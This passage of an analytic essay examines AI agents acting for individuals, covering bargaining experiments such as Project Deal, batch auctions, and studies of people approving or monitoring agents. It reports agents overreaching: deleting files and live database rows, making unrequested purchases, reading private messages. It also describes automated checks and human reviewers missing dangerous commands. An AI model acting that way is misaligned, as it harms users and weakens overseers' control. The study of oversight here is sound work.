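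## The case that more authority will not let individuals keep up

Giving an agent more authority saves only the time it would have spent waiting for its user. It doesn't make the agent think faster or bargain better. Once a customer lets her agent act without asking, she has no more authority to give it, but the phone company can still buy a faster agent. If hers takes 10 seconds per decision and the company's takes 1, hers is still ten times slower. On the fourth view, individuals therefore can't keep up by delegating more, and the rules should stop rewarding speed.

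### Delegates for everyone

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their economies and governments without any AI rebelling. Companies now need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, so both have reasons to serve people. Those reasons weaken as AI takes over the work. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a company that keeps strict human oversight while its rivals leave decisions to AI may become uncompetitive. Even managers who would rather keep people involved then come under pressure to remove them.

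"Gradual Disempowerment" suggests giving people AI delegates that would represent their interests faithfully and cope with the competition better than they could themselves. This is a brief item in a long list of remedies, and the paper stresses that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping humans' gradual loss of influence.

In June 2025, the paper's lead author argued in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (Kulveit, 2025) that such delegates would help only at the margin. Kulveit reasons that if everyone had an AI loyal to them personally, companies and governments would surely have loyal AIs too, since it would be strange if every citizen got one and the laboratories that build them did not. The outcome would then depend on whose AI was stronger. Every citizen might get some minimum, but anyone who spent more on computing would have a far more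 powerful representative.

Kulveit thinks this differs from the advantage large companies already have in hiring better lawyers than their customers can. People currently do the thinking for companies, and a customer who sues one can sometimes outwit them. If she has a cheap model and the company runs the best one available for as long as it likes, he expects hers to lose. He offers this as a bet. There is no good theory of how differences in reasoning power affect bargains, and his research group had to cut its experiments on the question almost to nothing for lack of money.

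He doesn't think equal agents would be enough either, because a company's agents can share what they learn and follow one plan. Suppose 10,000 customers use agents just as good as the company's to renegotiate their phone contracts. After a few hundred conversations, the company knows the price at which most people stop arguing, while each customer's agent has seen only its own. The customers would gain by acting together, but they want different things and somebody would have to organise them.

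One reader of the post replied that AI representatives whose users share values could coordinate much better than people do now. For example, the customers' agents could tell each other every offer they receive. This may be the best reply to Kulveit, because coordination would reduce the company's advantage even if no one got a faster agent or gave their agent much more authority. It would help less when the customers are competing with each other, such as for the same flat.

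Kulveit concludes that people also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. But Kulveit and colleagues had already explained that such a state may be hard to keep, because a government funded by taxes from AI companies depends less on its voters, and if it also pays them an income, it gains power over them.

### An advantage for the least careful

Another reader pointed out that individuals would also be racing each other. Wealthy people could afford more AIs, and smarter and faster ones, while incautious people could let theirs run with less supervision, so the winners would tend to be people who were already powerful and acted recklessly.

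Suppose two people want the same flat. One has told her agent to ask before it sends anyone her payslips, while the other's agent sends every document immediately and gets the flat. Next time, the careful applicant lets her agent send everything without asking. Neither now has an advantage, and both give their financial records to every landlord they apply to. Each made a sensible choice given what the other was doing, so better judgment wouldn't have prevented this outcome.

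Carelessness also causes losses. An applicant whose agent signs a terrible lease has to live with it, and she may supervise her agent more closely next time. Such losses do less to discourage carelessness when they come long after the competition is over, or when they fall on someone else, such as a flatmate whose payslips were in the same folder.

The reader who raised this problem wanted governments to assign every citizen an equally powerful AI. Each AI would hold its citizen's values and debate under fixed rules in a parliament the size of the population. That could suit politics, where votes are meant to be equal, but in commerce it would mean forbidding people to buy better agents. Even then, people with more capital could follow strategies that others can't afford.

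Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, are less pessimistic about a world of unequal agents. They distinguish between gaps in whether people can get an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. Speed is one part of quality, but they expect intelligence and access to tools to matter more for inequality. Providers have a reason to sell stronger reasoning and faster responses at premium prices. But if the gains from better models taper off, a basic tier may be good enough for most purposes, and running many similar agents also brings diminishing returns. They also suggest agents that serve the public good, which could fill in forms and claim benefits for people who would otherwise miss them.

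*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* mentions another remedy, credentials that would let an agent deal only with others of similar ability. This might work between two people trading a bicycle, but it would do little for the phone customer unless the company had to use a weaker agent whenever she did.

### Project Deal

Experiments can partly measure how much a user loses by having a weaker agent, and the best-known one involved real people and real belongings. For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office in December 2025 and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, the prices they had in mind and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each person's agent could then post items, make offers and close deals in a marketplace on Slack, the office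 messaging system. Nobody could step in once trading began, and the agents never asked their users for approval.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. One of the all-Opus runs was real, and the other three runs were simulated. In the real run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then brought in their things and exchanged them. Anthropic used all 782 deals from the four runs to estimate what difference the model made.

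| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more | Yes |
| Chance that a listed item sold | About 7 percentage points higher | No, but close |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | No |

The average price was about $20, so having the weaker model cost people roughly 12 or 13 per cent on each deal. Sometimes the gap was much wider. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. The averages may somewhat overstate the effect of haggling, because the agents chose their own trading partners and Opus may have found better opportunities.

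People did not notice the difference. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. If customers can't tell that their agent is losing them money, they have no reason to switch to a better one, and competition between providers won't do much to reduce the difference.

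People also could not make up for a weak model by giving it tougher instructions. Agents told to bargain aggressively sold things for about $6 more, but almost all of that came from their users' higher asking prices. Once Anthropic controlled for those asking prices, aggressive instructions had no significant effect on prices.

The experiment tested differences in ability, with speed and authority held equal. Agents in the Slack channel were selected at random to act, so faster agents had no advantage. Every agent had full authority to trade, yet the people with Haiku still got worse deals. That supports Kulveit's argument about unequal strength. The experiment doesn't show whether approving each deal would have helped or hurt them, or by how much. One employee's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned, a mistake he would presumably have caught if it had asked him first.

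Anthropic says in a footnote that the set-up does not reflect how it thinks agents should be deployed in the real world. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and the market was not designed to be especially competitive.

### Other unequal matches

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel published in September, had employees in six offices trade books through agents. The company then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did. The market fell short mostly because agents knew too little about the people they represented, not because they bargained badly. After a five-minute chat, an agent could predict which of two books its user would prefer 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A user might gain more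 by describing her tastes for ten minutes than by paying for a stronger model.

Studies with simulated buyers and sellers mostly agree that stronger models get better deals. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger versions of the same model did better both as buyers and as sellers. But the seller's model made much more difference than the buyer's, which makes it harder for a customer to catch up by paying for a better agent. According to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, buyers with weaker agents tended to pay around 2 per cent more than they would have in an equal match.

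On a $50 phone contract, 2 per cent is $1 a month, and a gap as large as Project Deal's would be about $6. The customer whose agent cut her bill from $70 to $48 saved $22. If she would not otherwise have haggled, even a weak agent leaves her much better off, although the company may gain even more. This is roughly what Kulveit means by help at the margin.

A stronger model may also bargain less selfishly. In one set of simulated supply-chain negotiations, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that GPT-5.2, the most capable of the three OpenAI models compared, struck more balanced deals as a buyer, leaving more of the gain to the seller. A company that bought the best model to get better terms from its suppliers could therefore get worse ones. Developers can influence how hard their models bargain. Before it sends agents into such negotiations, Anthropic has been asking law firms how they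 defend a client without crushing the other side, as Loupia (2026) reports in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*. Such restraint would protect people with weak agents, but someone who had paid for a strong one might reasonably doubt that it was acting in their interest.

### When the faster agent wins

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which customers' agents ordered Mexican food or hired contractors by talking to businesses' agents. The customers' agents accepted the first proposal they received between 60 and 100 per cent of the time and rarely took the third. Bansal and colleagues put the quickest business's advantage at 10 to 30 times. The bias was smallest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, but it still accepted the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13 per cent.

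In such a market, businesses would gain more by replying faster than by cutting their prices. But nothing in the simulation was about to sell out; the customers' agents rewarded speed because they failed to compare offers. A customer could try to correct this by telling her agent to wait for three proposals before choosing, which would make it slower but get her a better deal. *PriceBench* (2026), a later test of booking agents, treats the bias as something a model must overcome before its real preferences can be measured.

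Haggling quickly can be a disadvantage too. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), Doubao 2.0 Pro closed its deals in about two rounds when it opened as the seller, and scored 0.55 for the share of the gains it captured. GLM 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 took between four and five rounds and scored at least 0.75. The models differ in many other ways, so speed may not explain the whole gap, but a customer who chose the fastest of the three would have got the smallest share of the gains.

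When a task rewards speed, a faster answer can be worth some loss of quality, but only up to a point. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on trading shares and playing the fighting game Street Fighter. Giving up some quality for faster responses raised daily trading returns by up to 26.5 per cent. *StreamDecisionBench* (2026) scores decisions while the situation keeps changing. One model did better overall when it skipped its reasoning and answered 0.77 seconds sooner, but another saved 1.13 seconds the same way, lost 46 points of accuracy and did worse overall.

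*Choose Your Agent* (2026) shows how a deadline can prevent people from using a better AI model. The research team wanted an AI to help people in a live bargaining game with 60-second turns. A stronger model did slightly better in simulations, but it took more than 40 seconds to respond, so the team used a weaker one that took about 10. A company that gives customers five minutes to accept an offer similarly limits both the customers and their agents.

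These tests suggest that the value of speed depends heavily on rules that people chose, which is the main source of hope for those who want to change the rules. None of the tests measures what a person loses by taking half an hour to answer her own agent.

### How a batch auction ends a race

Stock traders have faced machine-speed rivals for much longer than phone customers have. Exchanges usually process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Suppose a trading firm offers to sell 100 shares at $10.01, and public news then makes the shares worth $10.05. The firm tries to cancel its offer, while nine other firms send orders to buy at the old price. All ten see the news at the same moment, but the exchange acts on whichever message reaches it first. If they are equally fast, the seller is too late nine times out of ten, and each time costs it $4. To cover such losses, it has to charge ordinary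 investors a little more on every trade.

A firm can win these races by being a millionth of a second faster than the others, until one of them becomes faster. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, mentions a private cable that cost $300 million. Defenders of fast trading reply that it makes markets more efficient and trading partners easier to find.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that the market's design causes the race for speed, and propose frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, then find the price at which the orders to buy and sell match. Everyone who trades in that batch would trade at this one price, regardless of who sent their order first.

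In the example, the seller's cancellation now arrives in the same interval as the nine buy orders. The exchange removes the cancelled offer before it holds the auction, so the seller loses nothing. If the seller fails to cancel, the nine buyers must outbid one another for the same 100 shares. If the two best bids are $10.05 and $10.04, the price is set between them, and the seller receives nearly the full value of its shares.

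A firm that is a millionth of a second faster than its rivals can still gain from news that breaks just before an auction, when only that firm has time to react. With auctions every tenth of a second, this applies to about one piece of news in 100,000, which would hardly justify a $300 million cable. In a letter to the American futures regulator, Budish and colleagues added that batching would probably make small, sudden crashes less likely, because continuous trading relies on computers being infinitely fast, which they are not.

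Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured what the races cost. They used the messages that firms had sent to the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel, because ordinary market data show only the winner of a race. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* puts the sample at 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015. For each of the hundred largest companies, there was about one race a minute, most commonly lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses.

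The average race was worth only about half the smallest amount by which a price can move. Together, the races added about 50p to the cost of a £10,000 trade, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating them would reduce the cost of trading on demand by 17 per cent. They put the total across the world's stock markets at about $5 billion a year, though they extrapolate this from one exchange. An investor is unlikely to notice 50p, much as Project Deal's participants didn't notice their worse deals.

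### Slower rules for everyday bargains

A landlord can run something like a batch auction by accepting applications until Friday and then considering them all together. An applicant who takes until Thursday to decide has the same chance as one whose agent applied within a second. Delaying every application by an hour would not have this effect, because whoever applied first would still be first in the queue.

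Batching also requires a way other than speed to choose the winner. An exchange uses price, but a landlord who did the same would favor the richest applicant instead of the fastest. A shop with 200 pairs of discounted headphones could take orders for an hour and draw names at random. It would have to limit each person to one entry, because a reseller's agents could otherwise submit a thousand.

The phone customer's problem is a deadline that the company chose, not a queue. A minimum response time would deal with that directly. If the company had to keep every offer open for 24 hours, she could stay in the loop for the whole decision and wouldn't miss an offer because she was in a meeting.

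The company would pay for her extra time, and would probably raise its prices to cover the cost. Suppose a hotel had to hold a $100 room for a day for anyone who asked. If half of those people declined, and the hotel then failed to resell the room one time in ten, it would lose an average of $5 per offer, or $10 per booking. Agents would increase these losses, because one agent could ask 50 hotels to hold a room and decline 49 of them, so the rule would need to limit how many offers a person can hold at once. Keeping a phone contract offer open would cost much less, because a phone company doesn't run out of contracts.

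Cooling-off rights let a customer cancel after she has agreed. In the European Union, people who buy online generally have 14 days to withdraw, with exceptions such as custom-made goods and hotel rooms for fixed dates. Such a right suits personal agents well because it makes a binding act reversible. Her agent can accept an offer at once, and she can review the contract that evening. But she has to look, and users of the deliberation website Habermolt rarely did. Sellers also bear the cost of returns, which could rise sharply if agents learned to order ten jackets and return nine.

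Notice periods work for changes that a company makes by itself. If it must announce a price rise 30 days ahead, it gains nothing by deciding quickly, and a customer who checks her messages once a week still has time to leave. The wait is a small burden when the company has planned the change, but it would be harmful in an emergency, such as when a bank needs to freeze a stolen card.

Rules that slow deals down don't make a weak agent stronger. Speed brought no advantage in Project Deal, and people whose agents ran on Haiku still got worse prices. But a customer with a whole day to decide can also check a competitor's price, compare offers with her neighbours or ask a friend who knows about phone contracts, and then approve the deal herself.

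### Enforcement and borders

A company could obey a 24-hour rule and defeat its purpose by keeping the $48 offer open for a day while charging $45 to anyone who accepts within five minutes. The rule would also have to cover discounts for accepting quickly. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of evasion of any limit on AI, and they think it will increase with the value the limit sacrifices. They therefore regard such limits mostly as stopgaps, though perhaps important ones.

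They also warn that limits work much less well if only some countries adopt them, because economic power may shift to the countries that don't. With consumer rules, the shift may start with the customer. If she tells her agent to find the cheapest headphones, it may buy them from a foreign shop whose offers last five minutes and whose sales are final. She saves $20 but loses her own country's protection, possibly without knowing it. Regulators could put pressure on the marketplaces and payment companies that foreign sellers use, but a small seller can reopen under another name.

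Rules are easier to enforce on businesses that can't leave. A landlord can't move a flat, and a phone network needs local masts and usually a licence. Regulators can also inspect the timestamps on their offers. These are some of the contracts where extra time helps most, since a hasty decision about a lease can bind someone for a year, while a hasty purchase of headphones from an overseas shop usually costs the buyer only the price of the headphones.

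## Whether people who approve or watch an agent catch its errors

A whole day to decide helps a customer only if she notices what is wrong with the deal. Whether she approves each of her agent's actions or watches with a stop button, she is checking work that is usually fine, and researchers knew long before AI agents existed that people do this badly.

### Why attention fails

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial plant can add to the problems with its human operators. An operator who no longer runs the process has to watch it for faults. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a commentary on her paper, quotes her account of experiments from around 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happened. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to watch for faults,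 and then asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied what happens when automation fails and a person has to take over. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions. When the system failed, people who had lost track of the situation took longer to decide. People who had more control over the task kept better track of the situation, most likely because they were still working through the problem instead of just receiving answers.

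Approving an agent's actions is less passive than watching them, but someone who has approved 50 requests and never had a reason to refuse one may stop reading them.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asked the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people answer these requests.

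A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work with the agent in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to "auto mode", an automated check that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user.

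The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent), while the check blocked 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic's totals imply the following breakdown.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved the command | 800 | 110 |

If each command had needed approval from both the tester and the check, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent. The testers would have added very little, because they blocked only six of the commands that the check missed, or 5 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent of those it blocked. With so few cases the difference could be chance, but it suggests that a person is a poor backup for software if both find the same commands hard to judge.

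Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17 per cent of the time. Those who had already answered 50 or more prompts blocked it about 5 per cent of the time, while the check did equally well throughout. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Fatigue is still a likely explanation for much of the drop, but it can't explain why testers blocked so few dangerous commands early in a session.

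The testers were working on a dummy project, with nothing of their own at stake. They might reasonably have assumed that nothing in it could break, and would probably have read more carefully if the command could delete their own photographs. But they were also professionals who knew they were being evaluated, which normally makes people more careful. Real users would have to be more than six times as good as these testers to match the check.

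Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the commands were clearly dangerous, which presumably made them easier for the check to recognise. A check could score 100 per cent by blocking every command, so the 89 per cent is hard to interpret without a count of false alarms. Willison, an independent developer, pointed out that the check would still have let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people miss dangerous commands than that the check would outperform them by as much in ordinary use.

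### Single acts and whole plans

In real use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are safe, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But testers late in a session rejected about 5 per cent of prompts for dangerous commands, close to the roughly 3 per cent of all prompts that users reject, so by that stage the danger seems to have made hardly any difference to their answers.

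Users treat plans very differently from other approval requests. When Claude Code proposes a plan and asks for approval, they reject it 39 per cent of the time. One reason may be that plans show them more. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) compared the ways agents ask for permission. Plans and previews of file changes gave the approver the most information, but most real prompts show only a single-line raw command.

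People who approve an agent's harmful commands sometimes don't have enough information to recognise the danger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In one of its examples, a command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't give enough information to judge the command's effect, with some incidents in both groups. Because the paper analysed only reports of damage, it can't show how often approval prevents it.

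The user also sees a plan before the work starts, when she still has her own wishes in mind, and she reads one plan instead of 50 commands. However, she may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, not because she has caught an error. Anthropic planted a dangerous command among the prompts but did not plant a dangerous step in a plan, so the 39 per cent figure shows that people engage with plans but doesn't measure how many bad ones they would catch. A sound plan can also go wrong when the agent carries it out. For example, a user may approve a plan to cancel the subscriptions she doesn't use, and the agent may then cancel one she does use.

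Developers report much the same habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them, and 21 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of being faster. Another had approved an action, and the agent then did something they hadn't expected.

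About 77 per cent of respondents said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent said they did so when a request was unexpected. This supports asking people to approve fewer, more serious actions, although the figures are self-reported. The share who say they read carefully is more than three times the share of Anthropic's testers who refused the dangerous command.

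Many users have stopped answering approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent had at some point turned off Claude Code's prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for its commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. These users would otherwise have no check, so the only drawback of an automated one is that it occasionally blocks a command.

### Harm in real sessions

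Anthropic also looked for harm in real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged for review. The users had agreed to let it analyse their data. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure was 2.4 per cent for flagged sessions under the automated check.

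Flagged sessions are not a random sample of all sessions, so these are not the chances that a session will go wrong. The ratio between the two modes may also be wrong. Suppose 1,000 manual sessions and 1,000 automated ones each include six with serious harm. If the monitoring flags 100 of the manual sessions and 250 of the automated ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates among flagged sessions are 6 per cent and 2.4 per cent, even though both modes are equally dangerous. The monitoring might flag more automated sessions because they run longer, for example, or because an attempt that the check blocked still looks suspicious.

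Users also chose their own mode. Someone whose agent can reach a company's live database may insist on approving every action, and those sessions would then include more serious accidents because the agent could do more damage. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the check is safer, but better evidence that serious harm still happens when a person approves the agent's actions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* earlier reported that the check missed 17 per cent of 52 real overreaches, and warned that the check doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes work. The company still advises people to review the agent's high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

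Anthropic made the check the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code from 14 August. On 22 October, it announced that the check would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same plans. People use these apps for much more than programming, but Anthropic's published figures come only from Claude Code. If an app can send an email or fill in an order form, its users rely on the check to detect a bad message or purchase, and nobody has published how often it does.

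### Reviewers who get used to an agent

Anthropic's testers tired within a single session. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for a slower change over seven months of 2025. They used public records of people reviewing code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. They studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed agents' code at least ten times, and compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second.

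The approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. Between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. The checks seem to have become lighter, yet the typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues suspect that the work was sitting in a queue.

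Reviewers didn't seem to have become more lenient in general. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June, while approval of agents' code rose. The agents' submissions didn't get smaller, and the rise in their approval was more closely related to each reviewer's experience than to the date.

Another explanation is that the agents got better. All four of the main agents in the study received updates that year, and Yu and colleagues can't rule this out because they had no direct measure of code quality. They argue that reviewers who had sensibly come to trust the agents would approve more but still inspect the code as closely. However, someone who reads good code closely may find nothing to comment on, so comments aren't a reliable measure of how closely reviewers inspected it. The results fit habituation, but an experiment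 with planted errors, like Anthropic's, would be needed to show that reviewers were missing more.

### Watching and stepping in

People with more experience of an agent often stop approving each action and watch it instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* measured this in Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20 per cent of the time, and this rose to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns (the work between one user message and the next), compared with about 5 per cent for new users.

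Anthropic takes the increase in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. On that reading, these users have moved from in the loop to on the loop but still supervise. Part of the increase may instead come from the change in how they can object. A user who approves each command can refuse a bad one, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she turns the prompts off, she can object only by interrupting, so she will interrupt more often even if she objects less often overall. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures as showing that experienced users grant much more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

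Most interruptions weren't emergencies. In about a third, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Half of the agent's turns ended within about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to spot and stop a mistake. Most importantly, a count of interruptions leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

Logs from outside the company show a similar pattern of intervention. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers of public projects who had agreed to record their work with coding agents. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns, but after about 46 per cent they corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something had failed. Most correction therefore came after the agent had finished its turn. Claude Code stopped to ask a question in only about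 3 per cent of turns, much less often than Anthropic had reported, so it is risky to count on an agent to ask when it is unsure.

This pushback didn't catch everything. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 where people wrote it all. Users pushed back about as often whichever way they worked. The sessions involved different projects and tasks, so the agent may not account for the whole gap. But it makes sense that users would notice a broken button and overlook a weakness with no visible effect until somebody exploits it.

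### From code to purchases

Evidence on everyday errands is much thinner. The closest test, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an agent through 18 actions in a simulated day built around a trip. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

One group approved or refused every action. A second group first set rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. The agent asked people in this group for approval only if their own rule was "ask". The table shows how often people in each group approved the unrequested actions when asked.

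| Action nobody had requested | Approved by people who decided on every action | Approved by people who had set rules |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
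| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |

People who decided on every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreach, far more than the 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's experiment. Several differences probably helped them. Overreach made up more than a third of what they saw, so they had reason to stay alert. The requests were in plain language and named the amount or the recipient, so one for a $25 lounge pass, for example, was easy to judge. The exercise also took less than two and a half minutes of their time, which is too short to get tired.

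Some of the approvals weren't mistakes. A traveller might be glad of $12 insurance she hadn't thought to ask for, and few people would object to a call confirming a flight. The participants may also have been more relaxed than they would be at home, because no real money was at stake.

A third group worked under something closer to supervision by exception. An AI model let eight routine actions through and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that overreached. This arrangement is meant partly to make people read more carefully by asking them less often. The participants spent longer on each request, about 12 seconds instead of 8, but they blocked 53.9 per cent of the overreach, slightly less than the people who saw every action. Fewer prompts might still help over a month, when fatigue has time to build up.

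The people who set rules did worst, blocking about 40 per cent of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was working, and they then approved two thirds of the overreach it asked about. Yan's groups had only 34 to 44 people each, and some of the rule-setters joined in a separate round of recruitment, so the ranking may not hold up. But all three groups felt highly in control, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how much overreach she stops.

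### From code to negotiations

Coding is in some ways the easiest place to supervise an agent. Anthropic notes that people can run and test software before releasing it, whereas checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. Anthropic estimated in its February study that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A programmer can let the agent finish and then throw away the half that is wrong, but the phone customer can't unsend a message that revealed the most she would pay.

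She also has some advantages over a programmer. She may approve one contract a month rather than 50 commands in an afternoon, so she should be less likely to approve out of habit. She knows what a two-year commitment would mean for her, while many of Anthropic's testers may not have understood what the dangerous command would do.

But a message may not show what it commits her to. If the company has just written "So that's $40 a month on our standard terms?", her agent might draft the reply "Yes, that works" when the two-year term is in a document that neither message quotes. The information needed to judge an action may be somewhere else, which *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies as a new problem with approving agents' actions. The paper also cites two recent studies of people overseeing agents. In one, people rarely noticed when an attacker had turned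 their agent against them. In the other, supervising an agent that operated websites helped people avoid manipulative pages, but it also narrowed their attention and gave them more to think about.

None of these studies measured how many users noticed a bad term hidden in a negotiation, so any advice for the phone customer is partly guesswork. Approving every message is probably the least useful thing she could do, because she would get many short requests with little context, and people did worst under those conditions. She would do better to spend the time on the plan, where she can settle the price and contract length before the agent starts. Watching the chat live makes sense mainly for steps she can reverse. The final approval is worth keeping if the request shows the monthly price, contract length and cost of leaving early, all taken from the company's own document.

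## How far unsupervised agents drift from the people they act for

A customer who approves only the final contract sees one of the hundreds of decisions her agent has made. If she also lets it run her household bills for months, it may move away from what she wants in small steps that each look reasonable. Drift is this growing gap between what an agent does and what its principal wants. Economists have studied a similar problem in managers, brokers and employees for about 50 years, and their theory implies that a sensible principal tolerates some drift.

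### What delegation costs

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) divides the costs of relying on an agent into three parts. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to control the agent's behavior, which includes setting budgets and rules as well as watching. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee good conduct. The residual loss is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would be best for her.

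Suppose the phone customer values her time at $30 an hour and spends 20 minutes writing a mandate and reading the result, a monitoring cost of $10. The agent's provider promises refunds if the agent breaks a mandate and sets aside $2 per customer to pay for them, which is a bonding cost. The agent signs a one-year contract at $48 a month when the same service was available for $45, a residual loss of $36. The agency costs total $48. Haggling by herself would have taken three hours, or $90 of her time, so she was right to delegate. Spending two more hours checking to recover the $36 would not be worthwhile, because it would take $60 of her time.

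*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that when a principal lets an AI agent take more kinds of action, monitoring costs fall because the principal reviews less, but the residual loss rises because more can go wrong.

These costs arise because the principal knows less than the agent. With hidden action, she can't see whether the agent is acting in her interest. The phone customer sees the $48 contract but not whether the agent tried any other company. With hidden information, she can't fully judge the agent's abilities or character before she hires it. An agent may also learn things during the job that she never sees, such as the contents of a seller's web page.

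Principal-agent theory applies to AI agents even if they want nothing for themselves. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that a conflict of interest is neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. An agent that wants exactly what its principal wants can still act against her wishes if it has different information. If both had the same information, a well-designed contract could in theory steer even a selfish agent.

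### How much freedom to give a biased agent

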